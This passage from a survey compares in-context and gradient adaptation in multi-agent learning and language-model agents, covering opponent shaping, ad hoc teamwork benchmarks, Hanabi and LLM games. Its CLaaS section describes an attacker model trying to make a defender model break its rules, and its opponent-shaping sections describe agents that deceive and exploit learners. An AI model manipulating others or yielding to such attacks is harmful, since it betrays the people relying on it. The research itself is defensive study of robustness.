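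M-FOS exploited both ordinary learners and LOLA agents. Lu and colleagues also created M-MAML, an opponent that follows the same idea as Meta-MAPG but uses exact gradients, because Meta-MAPG could handle only seven updates. According to the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS scored higher against all of these opponents than it would have under mutual cooperation. Preparing the starting weights for a learning opponent therefore did not protect the agent from an opponent that planned further ahead. However, M-FOS had an unrealistic advantage in these small games because it could read the opponent's exact policy after each update.

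Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agent adapts in context. It is a recurrent network that sees only the history of play, but its memory spans many episodes, so it can observe how the other player learns. After training against ordinary gradient learners, it held back from defecting early in an encounter, which encouraged them to cooperate, and then exploited them towards the end.

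Gradient learners are harder to influence in one respect, because they usually update on a batch of episodes played in parallel. Any single action in a batch of B episodes has only about 1/B of the influence on the update. Meulemans and colleagues' training rule, COALA-PG, adds up these small effects and scales down the reward from the current episode to match. M-FOS's rule doesn't scale this reward, so the immediate reward outweighs the benefit of influencing the learner. When the researchers trained the same network with M-FOS's rule, the network defected from the start.

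An exploiter can mislead an in-context learner within a single game of 100 rounds, but it has to wait for a gradient learner to update its weights. This delay makes gradient adaptation slower to exploit and also slower to help. None of these studies tested the same exploiter against both kinds of learner, so they show that both can be exploited but not which is more vulnerable.

### Beyond one small game

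Whether agents move from extortion to cooperation depends on the mix of agents in training. In an exact mathematical version of the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed groups of ordinary learners and agents that anticipate learning came to cooperate, even if they all started by defecting. Groups of only anticipating agents kept defecting. This matches the result Weis and colleagues found when they removed the simple strategies.

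LOLA agents reach cooperation in a related way, but it is fragile. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without being shaped in return. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead. With more steps, each agent's model of its opponent became too inaccurate, and the agents tried to extort each other and received little reward.

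There is some evidence from larger games, such as the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents learned to take mostly their own colour, about 80 per cent of the time when they could read each other's weights and 60 per cent when they had to estimate them. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

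Meulemans and colleagues used a game called CleanUp-lite, in which two agents pick apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Each agent earns more reward by picking apples while the other cleans, and each can freeze the other for five time steps. COALA-PG agents trained with a mixture of opponents shared the cleaning more fairly, froze each other less often and earned more reward than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with ordinary learners, the COALA-PG agents left most of the cleaning to their partners, but the ordinary learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the earlier methods.

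Scaling these methods up has required simpler designs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that M-FOS is hard to scale because it uses separate networks for playing and for planning its influence. A successor, SHAPER, uses one recurrent network for both, as Meulemans and colleagues' agent does.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to foundation models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. Their experiment doesn't test this. It used networks with 128 memory units in a game with two actions, and its simple opponents looked back only one round. A foundation model may also train on varied behaviour without being rewarded for responding to it.

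Hidden identities are another important condition. People and programs often know whom they are dealing with, from a name or a reputation. The labels that led to mutual defection gave more information than a name or reputation usually does, because they revealed a simple opponent's exact strategy. Nobody has shown how much an agent can know about its opponent before cooperation stops emerging in this way.

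## Unfamiliar teammates in Overcooked and Hanabi

A teammate who shares the agent's reward has no reason to exploit it, but the agent still has to find out how that teammate plays. If both cooks fetch onions, nobody has a plate ready when the soup is done. Researchers call cooperation with a partner the agent has never met and has made no arrangements with ad hoc teamwork. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind of cooperation, called ICRL4AHT, and found almost no in-context adaptation. The same group's earlier agent, OMIS, had done well in Overcooked, but it could see the whole kitchen and search ahead with the game's true rules.

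ICRL4AHT uses OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game in which each cook sees only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. The cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, and the recipe may change after each correct delivery. In some kitchens, a cook has to press a button to see the recipe, and each press deducts 5 points.

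### Learning from records of other agents

The benchmark's two main methods both train a transformer on recorded play and keep its weights fixed at test time.

Algorithm Distillation (AD), which Beaussant and Mounsif used for their running and reaching tasks, trains the transformer to predict a learning agent's next action from the record so far. Training minimises

L_AD = −(average over steps t of log π(a_t | history up to step t)),

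where a_t is the action the learner actually took. If the transformer gave that action a probability of 0.9, the loss for the step is 0.11. If it gave it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At test time, the transformer reads its own history instead and should keep improving as the learners did.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) predicts the best action instead of the learner's next one. It receives the current observation o and a sample of K steps of experience with the same teammate, which can be in any order. Its loss is

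L_DPT = −(average over j from 0 to K of log π(a* | o, first j steps of the sample)),

where a* is the action that the learner would choose in this situation at the end of its training. Averaging over j teaches the transformer to act on little evidence as well as on a lot.

In matching pennies, a learner that meets an opponent with q = 0.8 might play Heads half the time at first and almost always later. AD learns to reproduce both stages in order. DPT learns to predict Heads from the start if its sample of past rounds indicates such an opponent. While the evidence is still mixed, DPT uses posterior sampling, as OMIS's actor does.

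In ICRL4AHT, AD and DPT also have different information during an episode. AD's history grows with every step, whereas DPT's sample includes only finished episodes. DPT's only information about the current episode is what the cook can see at that moment, which is a handicap when the cook can see only part of the kitchen. For example, DPT has no record of a pot that the cook has just walked away from.

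### Trained partners for practice, hand-written ones for the test

For each kitchen, Jing and colleagues produced 80 training teammates with four reinforcement-learning methods designed to make teammates differ. One method rewards a teammate for working well with its own best response and badly with the best responses to other teammates.

They then trained a new PPO agent with each teammate for 60 million time steps. Each agent played 1,024 games in parallel, and they recorded the first 100 steps of every episode. They kept the 128 streams of play per teammate that had the best combination of final return and improvement. That left about 150 million steps for each kitchen.

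The test teammates came from four families of hand-written programs, with five variants of each:

- **Recipe-aware** teammates concentrate on finding out the recipe and complete little of the work alone.
- **Territory** teammates keep mostly to their own part of the kitchen.
- **Assembly-line** teammates specialise in one stage of the work, such as fetching ingredients or plating.
- **Utility-greedy** teammates weigh the value of each possible job against its distance and can finish dishes without help.

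The hand-written and trained teammates typically chose different actions in more than half of the situations the researchers sampled, so the test was out-of-distribution by design. Every teammate kept the same policy throughout, so the agent did not have to adapt to a changing policy. Each test lasted 100 episodes.

### Returns that did not rise

The table shows average returns with the new teammates in six familiar kitchens. The last column is for an agent that acts at random.

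| Teammate | AD | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly-line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All four families | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text reports an average of 12.4 for DPT, but in the tables that number is the random agent's score in one kitchen.

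In four of the six kitchens, the score depended mostly on the teammate, so it is a poor measure of how good the agent is. With a utility-greedy teammate, the pair scored 40 points (two dishes) when the agent was AD or DPT, and 35 to 40 when the agent acted at random. With a recipe-aware or territory teammate, pairs with AD or DPT scored zero.

The agents' scores differ more in the other two kitchens, and their ranking reverses from one to the other. In one, AD averaged 5.5 and DPT 9.1, against 0.2 for random play. In the other, AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while the random agent scored zero. The worst results came in that kitchen when teammates were recipe-aware, with AD scoring −18.0 and DPT −23.4, while the random agent again scored 0.0. A pair that served one more wrong dish than correct dishes in each episode would score about as low as AD and DPT did.

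Jing and colleagues say that in-context agents often do worse than random play. With new teammates in familiar kitchens, the average score was below random play in only one of six kitchens. Their description fits the second part of the benchmark better, where the kitchens were also new and AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and random play 8.0. In one of the new kitchens, a utility-greedy teammate scored 17.9 with a random agent but 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT, so the trained agents were probably getting in its way.

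Stronger evidence against adaptation is that the agents' returns stayed almost flat during an encounter. An agent with poor cooking skills could still improve as it got to know its teammate, but for every method, Jing and colleagues found only a small difference between the average return in the first 20 episodes and the average in the last 20.

The tables don't include a best response to each test teammate, so it is unclear how much the agents could have improved. Pairs that already scored 40 may have had little room to improve. But returns were also flat where scores were negative, and there an agent could have gained points just by no longer contributing to wrong deliveries.

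The researchers tried several changes, but none led to clear adaptation. The standard transformer could read 500 steps of history, or five episodes. In the kitchen with the worst results, extending this to 2,000 steps improved DPT's average from −15.9 to −8.7 but left AD's at around −8. Extending it to 10,000 steps brought only modest further gains. A transformer with three times as many layers and five times as many training steps did slightly better, but its returns were just as flat. Adding the teammate's actions to the input helped AD a little in familiar kitchens and hurt it in new ones.

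They also trained a version of AMAGO on the same records. This agent learns to maximise its return instead of imitating recorded actions, so it tests whether imitation was the problem. It averaged 8.3 with new teammates and 3.4 in new kitchens, and its returns did not clearly rise during an encounter either.

### Unfamiliar teammates are not the whole explanation

The agents had trained only with partners produced by reinforcement learning, so they might have failed because the hand-written partners were too different. To check this, Jing and colleagues tested AD and DPT with held-out teammates that were also produced by reinforcement learning. Returns were moderately higher, but the agents still improved little during an encounter. The change in the kind of teammate therefore explains part of the low scores, but not the lack of adaptation.

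The training records may be partly responsible. Each recorded learner spent its whole training with one teammate, so it never had to identify its teammate. It also learned from 1,024 games at once and from extra rewards for intermediate steps such as picking up an ingredient. The transformer's input includes only one of those games and only the points for deliveries, so it shows that the learner improved but leaves out most of the evidence behind the improvement.

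A short history adds another problem for AD. Each record contains 146 episodes, and a learner changes little over five consecutive episodes, so a transformer can predict the next action fairly well by copying the learner's recent behaviour. If it copies its own recent behaviour at test time, it will not improve. A short history can't be the only cause, though, because a history of 10,000 steps, about two-thirds of a record, still didn't produce clear adaptation.

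One policy may also work reasonably well with most of the 80 training teammates, since teammates who behave differently don't always call for different responses. If so, the agents would have gained little by learning to adapt, as with Population B, where Heads was always the right answer. Jing and colleagues did not test these explanations. They suspect that standard transformers need a separate component for inferring what the partner is like, and suggest rewarding agents for seeking information.

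None of the tested methods adapts by gradient steps. The PPO agents that supplied the records did learn by gradient steps, and the selected records end at an average return of about 40. But each PPO agent trained with its teammate for the equivalent of 150,000 full-length episodes. The benchmark therefore shows a weakness of in-context adaptation as the tested agents learned it, but provides no evidence that gradient adaptation would do better within 100 episodes.

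### Rewarding moves that reveal a partner

An agent can adapt in context only if its history contains useful evidence, which it sometimes has to seek out. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, trained an agent called PACE to do this in another version of Overcooked. The agent prepares food on one side of a counter, and its partner delivers the dishes from the other side. There are nine recipes, but each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes it prefers. A wall hides half of the kitchen, so the agent has to walk around it to see what the partner is doing there, although the walk itself earns no reward.

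PACE learns from reward over whole encounters of five episodes, like RL², but it also gets a bonus for making its partner identifiable. A second network, the identifier, reads the history and assigns a probability to each training partner. The agent's reward at each step is

r + c × (the probability that the identifier gives to the true partner),

where r is the ordinary reward and c sets the size of the bonus. With 18 equally likely training partners and no evidence, the probability is 1/18, or about 0.06. If a look behind the wall rules out all but two of them, it rises to 0.5.

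The bonus is based on mutual information, which measures how much the history reduces uncertainty about the partner:

I = H(partner) − H(partner | history).

H is the entropy, which is log n for n equally likely partners. In the example, it falls from log 18 = 2.89 to log 2 = 0.69, so looking behind the wall provides 2.20 units of information. Ma and colleagues use the probability for the bonus because, unlike its logarithm, it always stays between 0 and 1. They reduce c to zero during training, so by the end exploration is worthwhile only if it increases the ordinary reward. At test time, nobody knows the partner's identity, and the agent adapts with fixed weights and no bonus.

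With nine held-out partners, PACE succeeded 55 per cent of the time over the five episodes. The other methods succeeded about 5 to 11 per cent of the time, including a recurrent agent that kept its memory between episodes. A best response designed for each partner always succeeded. When the researchers removed the bonus but kept the identifier, PACE's success rate fell to 17 per cent, because the agent soon learned never to go behind the wall. The full agent went there about once per encounter.

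PACE also accepted early losses in Kuhn poker, where a player sees the opponent's card only if nobody folds. It reached a showdown more often in its first ten hands against a new opponent than in later hands, so it lost some chips but saw more cards. Over 100 hands, it averaged 0.047 chips a hand, compared with 0.027 for the best of the other methods and 0.077 for best responses.

These results show that an in-context agent can adapt to a partner within five episodes when it is trained to look for the right evidence. But the test was easier than ICRL4AHT in an important way, because the new partners followed the same kind of rules as the training partners and differed only in their preferences. When the partner changed halfway through a ten-episode encounter, PACE succeeded 44 per cent of the time, using a hand-written rule that detected the change from the rewards and cleared the history.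 Ma and colleagues did not compare PACE with MAML, Meta-PG or Meta-MAPG.

### Teams that face a new task together

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, reported successful in-context adaptation in teams. In their method, MAICC, each agent searches a memory for past episodes that resemble the current one and went well, and a transformer reads two or three of them before choosing an action. The memory combines recordings from training tasks with the team's own recent episodes. The share of the training recordings is

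β = exp(−4.6 × t/T)

in episode t of an encounter lasting T episodes. It starts close to 1, falls to 0.10 halfway through and ends at 0.01. The team therefore relies on general experience first and on its own experience later.

One test was a foraging game in which three agents, each seeing only the neighbouring squares, had to reach an item of food and pick it up at the same time. The food's position defined the task, so the agents could use earlier episodes to work out where to go. Other tests were battles from the video game StarCraft II. MAICC improved over 100 to 200 episodes and did better than the other methods in all six settings.

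In the most varied StarCraft setting, where a complete victory is worth 20 points, MAICC's average return in the final episode was 14.5. The average was 11.2 when the agents could retrieve only training recordings, and 12.2 when they could retrieve only their own recent episodes. The difference between 11.2 and 14.5 is good evidence that the agents used what happened during the encounter.

However, MAICC's agents never had unfamiliar teammates. Every agent on the team ran the same trained system, so they only had to learn about the task. ICRL4AHT's main test used a familiar task and an unfamiliar partner, so the two results don't conflict. Jiang and colleagues didn't test gradient adaptation either. They left out the optional fine-tuning stage of one baseline, MADT, because they considered gradient updates too computationally demanding and slow in practice.

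### Fine-tuning with new partners in Hanabi

Evidence on gradient adaptation to teammates comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The highest possible score is 25. Agents that train with copies of themselves often develop private conventions that a separately trained partner will misread. For example, a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card".

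Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured how quickly agents overcome such misunderstandings. Their measure, adaptation regret, is the total number of points a pair falls short by over T games:

regret = T × C* − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where C_t is the expected score in game t and C* is an upper limit, here 25.

Regret depends on both the starting score and the speed of improvement. Suppose one agent scores 12 in every game with a new partner, while another scores 4 for the first 100 games and 20 after that. After 100 games, their regrets are 1,300 and 2,100, so the agent that never adapts looks better. After 200 games, both have a regret of 2,600, and after that the second agent's is lower. A comparison of regret therefore has to state the number of games, and readers need the scores themselves to see which agent improved.

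The researchers fine-tuned five kinds of agent with groups of fixed partners, using the same Q-learning updates for all five. The simplest kind had learned by independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each player estimates the future reward of each action and treats its partner as part of the environment. Another had learned by off-belief learning (OBL), which trains an agent to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. This prevents private conventions, and OBL was one of the best methods at the time for zero-shot coordination, or playing well with a new partner without practice.

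Fine-tuning raised scores, as a consistent method should, but adapting to a partner trained with a different method took millions of games. Nekoei and colleagues concluded that no agent, even after careful tuning, could adapt well to a group of partners without thousands of games. Encounters lasted 100 episodes in ICRL4AHT and five with PACE in Overcooked. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but ordinary fine-tuning this slow would not help in encounters that short.

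The agents that initially did best with unfamiliar partners did not always adapt fastest. With the most varied group of partners, IQL and OBL started at the same score. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, but OBL had overtaken it by 200,000. Two agents trained with other-play, another method for zero-shot coordination, adapted less well than the same agents trained without it.

Part of the reason is that developers usually tested zero-shot methods narrowly, with partners trained separately but by the same method. OBL agents play well with other OBL agents, but they did poorly with partners trained by IQL and similar methods. With two of the three groups of partners, OBL started well below the other agents.

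Weights that score well at the start also aren't necessarily easy to improve, as L2E's rock-paper-scissors test showed. Zero-shot training optimizes only for performance before any update, so it doesn't select for weights that a later update would improve.

The fine-tuning settings made a substantial difference. The agents generally adapted faster with a somewhat higher learning rate than in their original training, and with fewer games running in parallel, which meant more updates per game. Keeping fewer past games for reuse also helped, up to a point. The best batch size depended on which agent was adapting to which partner, so it might be unclear what size to use with an unfamiliar partner.

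Nekoei and colleagues note that none of their agents had learned to adapt quickly before meeting the new partners. Their results therefore apply to ordinary fine-tuning and do not show how well MAML or Meta-MAPG would do in Hanabi.

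## Language-model agents

The Hanabi agents could play only that game and needed thousands of rounds to adapt to new partners. A language model, a transformer trained to predict text, starts with some knowledge of poker, bargaining and programming, and a user can explain a new game to it in words. A program turns the model into an agent by writing the current situation into its input and carrying out the action the model writes in reply. Like the smaller agents, this agent can adapt in context or by gradient steps.

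### Three games against the same opponent

Language models don't automatically make good use of a record of past games. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, meta-trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, to do so. Their method follows the same plan as RL², with written notes as the memory. An encounter consists of three games against one opponent, whose strategy stays fixed, and each encounter in training has four steps:

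1. The program picks an opponent from the training population without identifying it to the model.
2. The model plays a game and then writes a reflection on its mistakes and on what to try next.
3. The program adds the reflection to the model's input for the next game.
4. After the third game, the program scores the encounter and updates the weights.

The score for each game is the improvement over the game before,

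score for game n = R_n − R_(n−1), with R_0 = 0,

where R_n is the result of game n: 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. A loss, a draw and a win score −10, 10 and 10, which add up to 10, the result of the last game. The earlier results always cancel in this way, so the agent can afford to lose the first two games if it learns something from them. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because each move gets credit for later games at a discount of 0.6 per game. A move in the first game therefore still earns 40 per cent of that game's own result.

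For Tic-Tac-Toe, half of the training games were against a search program, which picks moves by simulating continuations of the game. The rest were against players that moved at random and players that favoured a particular pattern. For Kuhn poker, the opponents were conservative, aggressive or in between.

Training compares each result with the average of a group of similar encounters. Mixing opponents within a group would partly reward the model for facing an easy one, since a draw is a good result against the search program but a poor one against a random player. Yang and colleagues put only one type of opponent in each group, which raised the success rate in Tic-Tac-Toe from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent.

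The table shows final success rates against familiar kinds of opponent. None of the agents changed its weights at test time.

| Agent | Tic-Tac-Toe | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.9% | 64.8% |
| Untrained model with written reflections | 24.2% | 64.8% |
| Trained on single games | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| Meta-trained on the results of all games | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% |

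Every figure is a multiple of 1/128, so each test probably had 128 encounters. If so, MAGE beat the other meta-trained agent by nine encounters in Tic-Tac-Toe, which could be chance, and the agent trained on single games by 33, which is too many to be chance. In Kuhn poker, MAGE beat the untrained model by one encounter. Yang and colleagues give the game's theoretical maximum as 65.6 per cent, so there was almost no room for adaptation.

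The unseen opponents were a stronger search program in Tic-Tac-Toe and a near-equilibrium player in Kuhn poker. MAGE's draw rate against the search program rose from 81.2 per cent in the first game to 100 per cent by the last, and its success rate in poker reached the maximum of 50.8 per cent. Neither opponent had much weakness to exploit, so these tests show that MAGE played soundly but provide little evidence of whether it could exploit an unfamiliar opponent's habits.

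The rise in draws is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues define their measure as the chance of at least one success within the first k games, but they describe the results as those of the last game. Under the first definition, an agent that drew 81.2 per cent of its games would reach 99 per cent within three games without adapting. The comparisons between agents are safer because the same measure applies to all of them.

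### Imitating the other negotiator

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* tries to make language models adapt without any training. In its main game, a seller and a buyer bargain over a price for up to ten turns, then start again. The seller's costs are 43, and the buyer can pay up to 63. In the other game, two traders exchange goods that they value differently.

Access to its history was not enough to improve the bargaining of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. When two copies of the model bargained 20 times in a row with instructions to reflect and improve, one agent's rewards in the last five episodes were mostly about the same as in the first five.

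The study's remedy comes from fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s. The agent counts how often its opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays the best response to it. In matching pennies, if the opponent has shown Heads, Heads, Tails, the agent estimates that the opponent shows Heads two times in three. Showing Heads is then worth 0.33 a round and showing Tails −0.33, so the agent shows Heads. An opponent who knew the rule could predict every move, so the smooth version of fictitious play adds a little noise to these values before the agent chooses.

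With the right amount of noise, smooth fictitious play has a guarantee that covers any opponent, including one that keeps changing. Its regret after T rounds is

regret = (what the best fixed policy would have earned) − (what the agent earned),

and this grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The comparison is undemanding, however. Against an opponent that alternates between q = 0.8 and q = 0.2, every fixed policy averages zero. Regret also takes the opponent's moves as given, so it leaves out whatever the agent loses by teaching its opponent. The proof covers games with a short list of moves, not bargaining in free text.

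In a negotiation, the same message rarely appears twice, so counting doesn't work. A second language model reads the history, summarises the opponent's habits and predicts the opponent's replies. It is instructed to assume a favourable reply when it is unsure. The acting model proposes five strategies and writes a message for each. The program then simulates the rest of the negotiation from each message, with the second model in the opponent's role, and sends the message that led to the highest reward. This resembles OMIS's search, except that OMIS could try every legal action.

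The table shows gains in reward over the same model answering directly. The alternative method also chose among several messages, but a model judged them without simulating any replies. The two games may use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Method | Buyer | Seller | Trader going first | Trader going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simulation | +3.02 | +2.80 | +30.65 | +1.92 |
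| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judging only | +0.68 | +2.06 | +20.69 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3 | Simulation | +10.04 | +18.54 | +8.95 | +29.65 |
| Qwen3 | Judging only | +4.06 | +18.10 | −0.05 | +24.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | Simulation | +4.80 | +14.74 | +13.27 | +6.08 |
| Llama 3.3 | Judging only | −1.82 | +10.64 | −3.84 | +9.55 |

Simulation did best of all the methods in the study in 11 of the 12 cases, though some of its leads are much smaller than the margins of error. Part of the gain doesn't come from adaptation, because choosing the best of five messages would help even in a first meeting. But as the history grew, the agent also got better at using simulation to pick the message that would have worked best against the real opponent, which is evidence that it was learning about that opponent.

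The opponents were language models that kept their own histories, so they could adapt too. The study didn't compare its method with gradient updates.

### Three ways to learn from a stream of tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared context updates with weight updates in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, though on tasks with no opponent. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, and 109 tasks from four environments. Depending on the environment, the agent fixes faults in a software library, organises files through a set of apps, takes measurements in a simulated laboratory, or repairs faulty database queries. Tasks within an environment have a lot in common, so experience with early tasks can help with later ones.

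The tasks arrive one at a time, in five different random orders. The agent makes 16 separate attempts at each new task, and its score is its success rate on those attempts, before it learns anything from them. It then learns from those attempts and from at least one more unscored round of 16. Every score therefore measures what the agent carried over from earlier tasks.

**Replaying past attempts** is the in-context method. The program puts complete records of earlier attempts into the model's input, including what the agent did, what happened and how each attempt ended. The space for these records holds about 76,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the program needs a rule for what to keep. Of the four rules Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, the best kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding new ones once the space was full.

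**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) judges each attempt against others at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of its group.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A policy-gradient step weights each attempt by its advantage. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The updates change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model.

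**Self-distillation** uses a copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives extra information: a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed attempt. For every token the agent wrote, training moves the agent's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Suppose that at some point the agent gave running a test a probability of 0.2, and the teacher, which has read that the tests failed, gives it 0.6. The update then makes running a test more likely, even if all 16 attempts failed. This method also trains an adapter, and the teacher's weights slowly move toward the agent's.

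The researchers combined each weight-update method with each context rule. The table shows average success rates with the best context rule, where there is one, and standard errors for the overall mean.

| Method | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% ± 0.4 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% ± 0.3 |
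| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% ± 0.7 |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% ± 1.0 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% ± 1.6 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% ± 1.3 |

Context helped far more than weight updates. Even the worst of the four context rules reached 43.5 per cent, well above GRPO alone. GRPO was slightly ahead only in the database tasks, which were also the longest stream, with 44 tasks against 21 or 22 in the others.

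The benefit of adding GRPO to the best context rule is less certain. In the five task orders, the changes were −0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 percentage points, so most of the average gain of 2.2 points comes from one order. But GRPO raised the mean under all four context rules. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came with a rule that stored both failed and successful attempts until the space was full.

Weight updates may be most useful once the context has no room left. In an experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the context space allowed for software tasks was full by the fifth task, and the agent with fixed weights could add nothing more. Over the remaining tasks, that agent succeeded 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 43.5 per cent for the agent whose weights were updated with GRPO. The researchers caution that updates made before the space filled up could explain the difference.

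The methods had unequal resources. GRPO learned from 32 attempts per task and took eight gradient steps, while self-distillation learned from 48 attempts and took three. The context method also benefited from repeated attempts, because it could choose a success from as many as 32. An agent with only one attempt at each task would have fewer successes to replay, and it couldn't use GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same task to compare.

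### Skipped checks

The researchers examined the agents' behavior to find out why context helped. Agents that could see past attempts searched the software library less, read less documentation and surveyed the laboratory less often. They also finished sooner, which fits the idea that they were reusing knowledge about the environment instead of rediscovering it.

Agents with context also skipped steps that each new task needed. In the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query to test it. In one task order, all 16 attempts at the last task did this, whereas an agent without adaptation ran a query every time. An agent can learn from a past attempt how the tables fit together, but not whether a new answer is right.

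Adding GRPO restored many of these checks but not the unnecessary searches. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, or $29.75 each. In one attempt with context alone, the agent asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. In an attempt with both context and GRPO, it asked for the right amount and read the requests back before submitting. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with the combination. The share of attempts in which it inspected the result after its last change rose from 6 to 44 per cent.

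GRPO may restore checks because all the attempts in a group have the same past attempts in view, so they differ only in what the agent then does. If the attempts that include a check succeed more often, the update makes checking more likely. Self-distillation did not restore checks as consistently. Its teacher also relies on extra information in its input, which Mirtaheri and colleagues suspect encourages similar shortcuts.

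However, agents that checked more didn't always succeed more. On another database task, agents with context and GRPO queried the database in all 16 attempts and succeeded in two, while those with context and self-distillation never queried it and succeeded in six. To establish that the checks caused the improvement, researchers would have to force agents to check or prevent them from checking.

The team also retested the final agents that combined context with GRPO, using tasks the agents had already seen and testing their updated weights and stored attempts together and separately. On the software tasks, one such agent succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time with both, 32.1 per cent with its updated weights alone and 23.6 per cent with its stored attempts alone, so it had come to depend on both. Stored attempts from any of the other three environments improved results on the software tasks but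 made them worse on the apps.

### When weight updates did better

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in a task with an opponent. A defending model, Qwen3-8B, has to follow several rules while an attacking model sends it messages designed to make it break one. The attacker gets up to three tries in each scenario, with feedback after each. The defender worked through 100 scenarios in five batches of 20, learning as it went.

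The table shows how often the defender followed its rules. The middle column covers batches it had not yet reached, and the last column covers all 100 scenarios at the end, including those it had learned from.

| Method | Batches not yet reached | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% ± 1.3 |
| Context | 28.3% | 24.1% ± 1.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% ± 8.5 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% ± 3.2 |
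| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% ± 1.2 |

Fallah and colleagues ruled out GRPO because a deployed agent meets each situation only once. PPO and REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, can learn from a single attempt. The middle column is the fairer comparison with the results of Mirtaheri and colleagues, who also scored agents before they learned from a task. Weight updates did best in both columns, and context did slightly worse than no adaptation.

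The context agent was weaker than the one in the other study. Its context held 20,000 tokens, about a quarter as many as the other agent's. It kept the attacker's messages and the feedback from earlier scenarios but not the defender's own replies, so its input contained many attacks but no complete example of a good defence. In the app tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues had found that replaying only successes worked much better than including failures, though the difference was smaller or absent in other tasks.

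The two tasks also require different kinds of learning. A note about where a file is kept helps as soon as the agent reads it. Fallah and colleagues argue that notes about past attacks help less, because every scenario combines new rules and the defender has to satisfy all of them, while the attacker needs to break only one. The learning that carries over is closer to a habit, such as giving the rules priority whatever the user writes, and weight updates may instill habits better than notes do. Neither study tested this explanation.

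Differences in feedback may explain why self-distillation came first here but fell below the baseline in the other study. After each failure here, the teacher received feedback that the message had been an attack and that the rules took priority, which applies to every scenario. In the other study, the teacher often received a solution to one task, which may not have helped with the next. The contest included no ordinary users, so it doesn't show whether the trained defender became too suspicious of harmless requests.

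Learning from so few attempts required reusing old ones. When REINFORCE++ discarded each attempt after one update, the defender reached 31.2 per cent. Keeping attempts for up to 25 updates raised this to 43.9 per cent, but at 50 the training collapsed because the stored attempts came from a policy that no longer resembled the current one. Meta-PG used importance weights to correct for the same mismatch in the sumo matches. Self-distillation was still improving at 50 updates.

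It is less clear how well the attacker adapted. The untrained defender held out in 54.3 per cent of scenarios when the attacker had one try and 27.2 per cent when it had three, which Fallah and colleagues take as a sign of adaptation. But if one successful attack counts as a defeat for the defender, three independent tries would have reduced 54.3 per cent to about 16 per cent. The tries were not independent, because scenarios differ in difficulty, but the extra attempts alone could still explain the whole drop.

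### Training within a single episode

In both of these comparisons, agents updated their weights between attempts. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated them during an attempt, an approach called test-time training. Every five steps, the agent makes two gradient updates to better predict its own recent reasoning, the latest observation or a summary of progress. The method uses no reward, and the adapter is reset for each episode.

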